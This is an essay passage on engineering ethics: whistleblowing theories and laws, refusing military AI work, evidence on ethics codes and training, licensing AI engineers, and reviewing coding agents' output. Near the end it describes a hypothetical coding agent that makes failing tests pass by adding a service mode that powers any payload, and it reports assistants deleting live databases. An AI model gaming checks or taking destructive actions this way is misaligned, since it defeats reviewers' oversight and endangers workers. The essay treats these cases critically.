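Some scholars think whistleblowing needs a justification because it is disloyal, though Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* notes that others question this. Employers often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison, so the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) raises the question of whether anybody can have a duty to become one. De George sets a high standard for such a duty. TU Delft's *2.4.1 When is whistle blowing morally required?* also cautions that an unjustified report may harm the organisation.

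The philosopher Michael Davis thinks De George's conditions fit real whistleblowers badly. People normally have a duty to save strangers only when doing so requires a modest sacrifice, and whistleblowers often lose their careers. They also rarely succeed, so few could have met the fifth condition beforehand. Some of the best-known whistleblowers had no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, testified about the launch after the shuttle had exploded.

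Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. Roughly, an engineer must speak out if she justifiably believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. She speaks mainly to avoid taking part in a wrong, so she doesn't need to be confident that she will stop it. Complicity explains better than De George's conditions why the duty falls on the rail's designer and not on a cleaner who happens to read her memo. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the theory and cases such as Challenger.

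Both accounts leave it uncertain whether the engineer must report. She has documented evidence, and a report to a regulator might well prevent harm, but nobody knows how likely a shooting is. Her manager may have weighed the same facts and reasonably disagreed. If so, the company isn't clearly doing wrong, and Davis's duty doesn't arise. Reporting would be permissible if she has tried every channel in the company that could work in time and been ignored, but it is hard to call reporting a duty.

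Suppose instead she has shown that anyone with a stolen password can steer the robots, but the sales team keeps telling customers the robots are secure. The danger is easier to prove, a software update could fix it, and the company is deceiving its customers. On either account, she should report the problem if her superiors do nothing.

The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* objects that De George doesn't account for the courage it takes an engineer to follow his guidelines. That is true, but companies and legislators can reduce how much courage it takes by protecting people who object.

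### Who the law protects

A British engineer has fairly broad protection under the Public Interest Disclosure Act. According to the Engineering Council, the act covers workers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest and who report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health and safety, or environmental damage. They don't have to report internally first, and a contract can't validly forbid them to blow the whistle. The legal test depends on whom they tell. In exceptional circumstances, members of the armed forces and people working on national security may have no protection under the act.

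The EU's whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. That doesn't help much with the site robot, which the Act mostly doesn't cover directly, but the directive already applied to breaches of product safety and data protection law. An engineer who learns that the company secretly helps a refinery to film its fitters would therefore be protected, even though nobody is in physical danger.

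California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, protects a much narrower group. It covers only employees of the companies that train these models whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who can act. These provisions don't cover a contractor who tests the same model or a salesperson who learns that it failed a test. A broader bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors.

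For the engineer who designed the rail, the outcome depends heavily on where she works:

| Law | Would it protect her if she reported the open rail? |
|---|---|
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Probably, because she reasonably believes that it endangers people |
| EU whistleblower directive | If she has reasonable grounds to think the rail breaks an EU rule, such as the Machinery Regulation's duty to design for foreseeable misuse |
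| California's SB 53 | No, unless her company trains frontier models and she works on their most serious risks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not unless Congress passes it, and then only if the rail falls within its definition of an AI danger |

These laws mainly protect people who report, so an engineer who simply refuses to work on the rail may have less protection than one who sends the memo to a regulator. She should get legal advice before doing either. A tribunal may compensate her for losing her job, but only months later, and she would still have to find another employer.

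### Refusing military work

The engineer and her manager agree that a security contractor shouldn't put a gun on the robot. They might disagree much more deeply if the buyer were their own country's army and the use were lawful.

Some ACM members complained that a duty to avoid harm was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems are meant to cause harm. The code's drafters revised the guidance in response, according to Communications of the ACM. When harm is an intentional part of a system, the final code requires those responsible to ensure that it is ethically justified. An engineer may therefore build weapons without breaking the code, but she can't justify it merely by saying that they are legal.

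In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, in which the company helped the US defence department analyse drone footage with AI. Some employees resigned. The protesters argued that Google should stay out of the business of war, and that software for recognising objects in the footage could end up helping to choose targets. The company replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. Supporters of the project argued that better analysis could save soldiers' and civilians' lives. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building weapons, though it dropped that commitment in 2025.

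The staff therefore changed their employer's conduct for some years, but the project continued with other contractors. That is a poor result if we judge a refusal by the harm it prevents, as in De George's fifth condition for whistleblowing. It looks better on Davis's view, because the people who objected no longer contributed to work they thought was wrong.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused, as a company, to let the US defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI could do with people's data. The department answered that it already had to obey the law and that a private supplier shouldn't dictate how the armed forces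 operate. When the talks failed, the government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

The department has a serious argument that elected governments should set such limits. Voters can remove a government but not an engineer or a chief executive. Officials may also know about threats that they can't disclose to a supplier. And if only a few companies can build the best models, their terms of use become a kind of defence policy that nobody voted for. A company could use that power to help a government it likes as easily as to restrain one it distrusts.

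Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs) that debates about military AI focus too much on legal compliance, when "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". Law also tends to lag behind technology. If no legislature has yet considered whether a machine may choose its own targets, the legality of such machines is weak evidence of what voters want.

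The democratic argument is persuasive about who should make rules for everyone, but weaker as a reason why a particular engineer must do the work. Many democracies with conscription have excused conscientious objectors from fighting, and an engineer who declines a project leaves the government free to hire somebody else. The same is broadly true of a company, but less so as its product becomes harder to replace. The department was legitimately worried about depending on a supplier that might refuse a use mid-operation, but it could have bought from another company, which makes the supply-chain label harder to justify.

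If the army orders 20 site robots with open rails, the engineer can ask what they are for, object in writing and decline to work on them. She shouldn't agree to the work and then hide a software lock that disables a mounted weapon. That would deceive her employer, as the fuel-tank engineer did, and it could get a soldier killed. She can also argue in public for a law on armed robots, since she knows more than most people about what a walking robot can carry. The Engineering Council accepts that individual engineers can't settle some ethical issues, which need open discussion across society.

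## Whether codes, training and licences change what engineers do

Under the professional codes, the engineer who designed the payload rail should object to shipping it without a lock. It is less clear whether engineers who have read a code behave differently from those who haven't.

### Testing the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this question on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then read 11 vignettes about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer. For each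 one, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. Two of the vignettes resembled real scandals. One was about an engineer at the driverless car company Waymo who took code home before joining a rival, and the other was about Volkswagen's emissions software. The numbers who chose the worse option were:

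| Choice | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy work data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |
| Write software that cheats a test | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |

40% of the professionals would have written the cheating software, although 100 of the 105 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

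The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference on one vignette only if it was about 27 percentage points or more. They would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten. On a vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose one of the answers, compared with 50% of those without it, but this gap was not significant once the researchers had allowed for testing 11 vignettes.

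The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants only predicted what they would do, with no delivery date to meet or job to lose, and none had spent ten years in a profession that took the code seriously. The rail's designer might find the code more useful to quote to her manager, but a questionnaire that people answer alone can't measure that.

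The study was a variation on a 1998 experiment with business students, which also found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 experiment with developers since, so it is weak evidence that codes do nothing. There is even less evidence that the ACM code changes developers' decisions. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, still called keeping the code up to date "an admirable thing", according to NC State (2018).

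The result may be partly because the researchers favoured vignettes on which people in a trial run had disagreed, and a code helps least when its principles conflict. In an article summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jan Gogoll and colleagues argue more generally that codes barely guide ethical decisions in software development.

Knowing about a scandal may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen affair would have written the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Ethics in Decision Making* (2022) suggests using such stories as lessons, though it notes that the sample was small. The students who knew the story may also have been more careful to begin with, or may have recognised which answer would look bad. Still, the robot company could tell new engineers about James Liang's prison sentence in five minutes,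 and would lose very little if the story had no effect.

### Teaching ethics to engineers

The evidence on teaching is more encouraging, though it comes mostly from surveys. In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech describe a survey of over 500 working engineers. Those who had formal training in ethics and public welfare at university were 30% more likely than those who hadn't to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have acted on one.

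These figures are relative, so the absolute differences may be smaller than they sound. If 20% of the untrained engineers had noticed an issue, the figure for the trained ones would be 26%. The survey also can't show that the training caused the difference. Students who already care about the public may choose ethics courses and remember the lessons better. People who have taken an ethics course are also more likely to call a problem "ethical" when a researcher asks.

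Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022) studied whether public welfare responsibility training in engineering education shapes how engineers respond to dilemmas. Trained engineers felt better prepared, and they were less likely to dismiss a dilemma as irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable about reporting it, or to expect colleagues to respect them less for doing so. The last finding matters for the rail's designer because fear of losing her colleagues' respect could stop her from reporting a problem before any whistleblowing law became relevant.

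But an engineering degree as a whole may have the opposite effect. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, used surveys that followed students at four American colleges and argued that their interest in public welfare may decline during their studies. Following the same students is a better method than comparing graduates afterwards, though students change for many reasons besides their courses.

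Students also notice what their teachers value. Goldenkoff and Cech cite a 2018 study of over 50 engineering professors, more than a quarter of whom regarded ethics and social effects as outside "real" engineering. About a third of the students in their own interviews were apathetic about these subjects, and one said they would be "furious" at having to pay for an ethics class. A separate ethics lecture at the end of term probably won't persuade that student, but a robotics assignment might if students lose marks for an emergency stop that is easy to cap.

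Some AI conferences have tried to make researchers think about the consequences of their work by requiring a written statement. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required one on the work's broader impact. But authors usually write the statement after finishing the research, when it is too late to choose a different project. They can also copy it, as developers who publish AI models usually do when they describe risks at all. A short conversation before the project starts would probably do more good.

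### Knowing about a harm without being able to prevent it

Teaching helps only if engineers can act on what they have learned. For *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu and Collins (2026) interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, building their explanation from the interviews rather than testing an existing one. In every interview they found what they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers knew about the harms and often wanted to prevent them, but couldn't. One participant thought all the concerns were valid but said "none of them get raised".

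The study identifies five barriers, which could each affect the payload rail:

- Fragmented responsibility. The further an engineer works from the users, the easier it is to leave a problem to someone else. The supplier of the robot's language model has never met a fitter.
- Compliance instead of ethics. Once the rail's risk assessment has a signature, nobody asks about the rail again.
- Incentives. Leaders reward speed over rigour, so the manager who ships in six weeks gets the bonus.
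- Money. Commercial pressure wears down an engineer's motivation over the years, and by her fourth product she may no longer write the memo.
- Skills. The company asks engineers for ethical judgments that they have no training to make.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, as concluding that training individual engineers harder won't make a difference. That goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers didn't compare trained engineers with untrained ones, and the fifth barrier they identify is a lack of training. The interviews better support the narrower conclusion that training won't be enough while raising a concern damages an engineer's career.

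Interviews also show how engineers see their workplaces, which may differ from how the workplaces are. Few people admit that they didn't care, and someone who kept quiet has a reason to remember that speaking up was impossible. A manager might remember the same events differently. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviewees, but the researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings.

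*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) cites a study by Widder and Nafus, who found that building software in separate modules encourages engineers to pass responsibility to another team or along the supply chain. Modular design therefore worsens the problem of many hands. Smart and Katila studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that companies' policies, practices and results bore little relation to one another, and that even these workers struggled to get others to prioritise ethics. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that AI researchers often know their work could serve military or surveillance purposes but lack the institutional power to influence how others deploy it.

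Companies also seem to hire fewer people to raise such concerns. According to Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, posts such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while compliance jobs grew. Growth in compliance jobs would explain part of this fall in share, but the number of ethics posts also fell unless the total number of responsible tech jobs grew more than sevenfold.

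None of this excuses an engineer from doing what she can. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, argues that it is morally unjustifiable for the market to make developers central to the business while treating them as marginal moral agents. It also observes that the market lets developers avoid thinking about their own responsibilities. The rail's designer may be unable to delay the launch, but she can still spend 40 minutes on the paintball test and send the memo, and her employer is responsible for making sure someone reads it.

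### Licensing AI engineers

If engineers lack power, licensing is one way to give them some. Sharma (2025) proposes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that a licence be required to build commercial AI products. People have argued about licensing software engineers for decades, as the security expert Bruce Schneier points out in *Licensing AI Engineers*. A witness mentioned the idea at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham professor Chinmayi Sharma imagines a Hippocratic oath for AI*.

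To get a licence, an engineer would have to complete standardised training and demonstrate competence, and would then have to follow compulsory technical and ethical standards. A federal board of engineers and members of the public would set the rules, investigate complaints and impose penalties ranging from a fine to the loss of the licence. The board would also decide what counts as AI engineering. This is difficult because training a model surely counts, but compiling the data for it might not. Academic research and open-source work that engineers don't sell to the public would generally need no licence.

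#### How a licence would give engineers more power

At present the manager can overrule the rail's designer and, if she refuses, give the work to a colleague. If engineers were licensed, the colleague would face the same rule and would also risk losing a career. Sharma compares this with a hospital, which can't make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating them negligently. This is probably the best argument for licences, because licensing would change what happens after an engineer refuses.

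Engineers could also face malpractice claims, but courts would judge them by their profession's customary practice, as described by other experts in testimony. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give employers a reason not to put engineers in risky positions. Licensed engineers could take their credentials with them if they changed jobs or started a company. To write common standards, the profession would need its members to share information about failures, as people in aviation do.

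#### The comparison with medicine and civil engineering

A walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that whoever was in charge of that part would catch any mistake. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected his defence that each engineer answered only for his own part. It held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same principle to AI, making whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the choice of data to the testing.

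For the robot, this would mean that somebody had to sign off on the rail, the connector and the planner together, and could not escape responsibility by saying "I only drew the rail." But the Hyatt engineers already had licences and the walkway still fell, so the seal was more useful for establishing who was responsible than for preventing the mistake. Licensing also applies less readily to robots than to bridges, because most American states don't require a licence for engineers who design products for an employer.

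The example of technical errors comes from medicine. During the Covid pandemic, researchers and companies rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use, and another commentator found basic errors in how people had trained or tested such tools. A licence could well help with these errors, because competent engineers already recognise them. It would help less with the rail until the profession had a standard on misuse, because engineers would have no rule to point to.

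#### Objections to licensing

Many people doubt that AI engineers have enough agreed knowledge to test. For this reason, the legal scholar Bryan Choi is sceptical about treating them as professionals, though he has suggested doing so for other software developers. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, answers that medicine and law also involve judgment, and professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices. Engineers could already agree that someone who builds a predictive model should understand basic statistics. This argument is convincing for a minimum standard, but anything more detailed could go out of date quickly. The psychiatric diagnostic manual that Sharma admires took thousands of experts six years, and an AI standard that took as long would describe outdated systems.

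Licences can also protect their holders from competition. In America, cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and licensing boards controlled by practitioners have kept competitors out. Sharma replies that much of the evidence against licensing is anecdotal, and that even its harshest critics accept it where customers can't judge quality. She proposes an AI board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising members, and a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the standards. She admits that state medical boards lack the money and staff to police doctors. An AI board would need plenty of both to investigate some of the world's richest companies.

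Companies might also move the work abroad. Legislators could limit this by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in the country. The robot company could then hire programmers anywhere, but it couldn't sell to an American refinery without an engineer's seal. The requirement wouldn't work for a model whose weights a foreign developer has published, because anyone can download it without buying anything.

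The last objection is that firms, not engineers, decide what to build. Brookings' *Researchers united* notes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a new model, because a company's leaders control budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Sharma replies that executives lack the expertise to know what is feasible or how long it will take, and that a hospital's board also sets budgets but still has to accept the limits of clinical practice. This reply only partly succeeds, because hospitals accept those limits when doctors broadly agree on what negligent treatment is. Engineers who disagree about whether a connector is necessary can't hold their employer to a shared standard, and the manager will look for a licensed engineer who agrees with him.

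The Manchester interviewees complained about their position more than their knowledge, and licensing would at least address their position. But it could also become the kind of formality they described, if a company employed one licensed person to sign everything.

### When AI writes the code

An engineer's seal is meaningful only if the engineer has checked the work, which becomes difficult when AI agents write much of the code. The open questions in *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, include who keeps control of agent-written code and responsibility for it, and whether long reliance on agents makes developers less able or willing to recognise ethical issues. The paper also warns that an agent may make a decision that involves values without flagging it.

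Suppose an agent is writing the connector's software, and a test keeps failing because its payload isn't on the approved list. The agent adds a service mode that powers any payload, and the tests now pass. The service mode takes up a few lines in a change of 12,000 lines, which the agent may have produced in a morning. If the engineer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, she needs 40 hours to review the change, but her manager wants her approval by the end of the day.

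An engineer who reviews a coding agent's work is likely to overestimate how well she has checked it. Sharma cites a 2022 Microsoft review of research on overreliance, in which Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu found that users often overestimate an AI system's accuracy and don't realise when they have given up control. That research covered AI users in general and predates today's coding agents, so it doesn't measure how many faults a skilled reviewer would miss now. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good changes in a row has less reason to read the next one closely. Tesla drivers had the same difficulty staying attentive in a car that usually steered well.

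*On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation* (Lee, 2026) applies the ACM code to these tools. Coding assistants are known to have deleted companies' live databases, so Lee regards such destruction as a foreseeable result of using them. He also thinks a small-print request to check an AI's output is closer to lip service than to avoiding harm. The same criticism applies to a manager who tells engineers to review everything but sets a pace that makes this impossible.

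The engineer is still responsible for what she approves, as the environmental engineer was when he sealed AI-drafted plans he had only skimmed. But the manager who made a proper review impossible is responsible too, and so is the agent's supplier for faults it could have foreseen. If the company blames only the engineer, she becomes what Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

The engineer should concentrate on what could hurt someone, because a duty to read every line would be unrealistic. She can plug an unapproved payload into each new version and see whether it gets power, which takes a few minutes and would reveal the service mode if it is on by default. She can also bar the agent from changing the approved list or the code that enforces it, and have a second person read any change to that part, which might be 200 lines instead of 12,000.

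*(No) Separation of Concerns* also proposes an experiment on whether phrases such as "the agent decided" make people hold suppliers and deployers less responsible. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI more than its user when the AI had chosen the method, so such phrases may well have that effect. Without waiting for the result, the company can use its report on the service mode to name the person who let the agent edit the connector's code and the person who approved the change.
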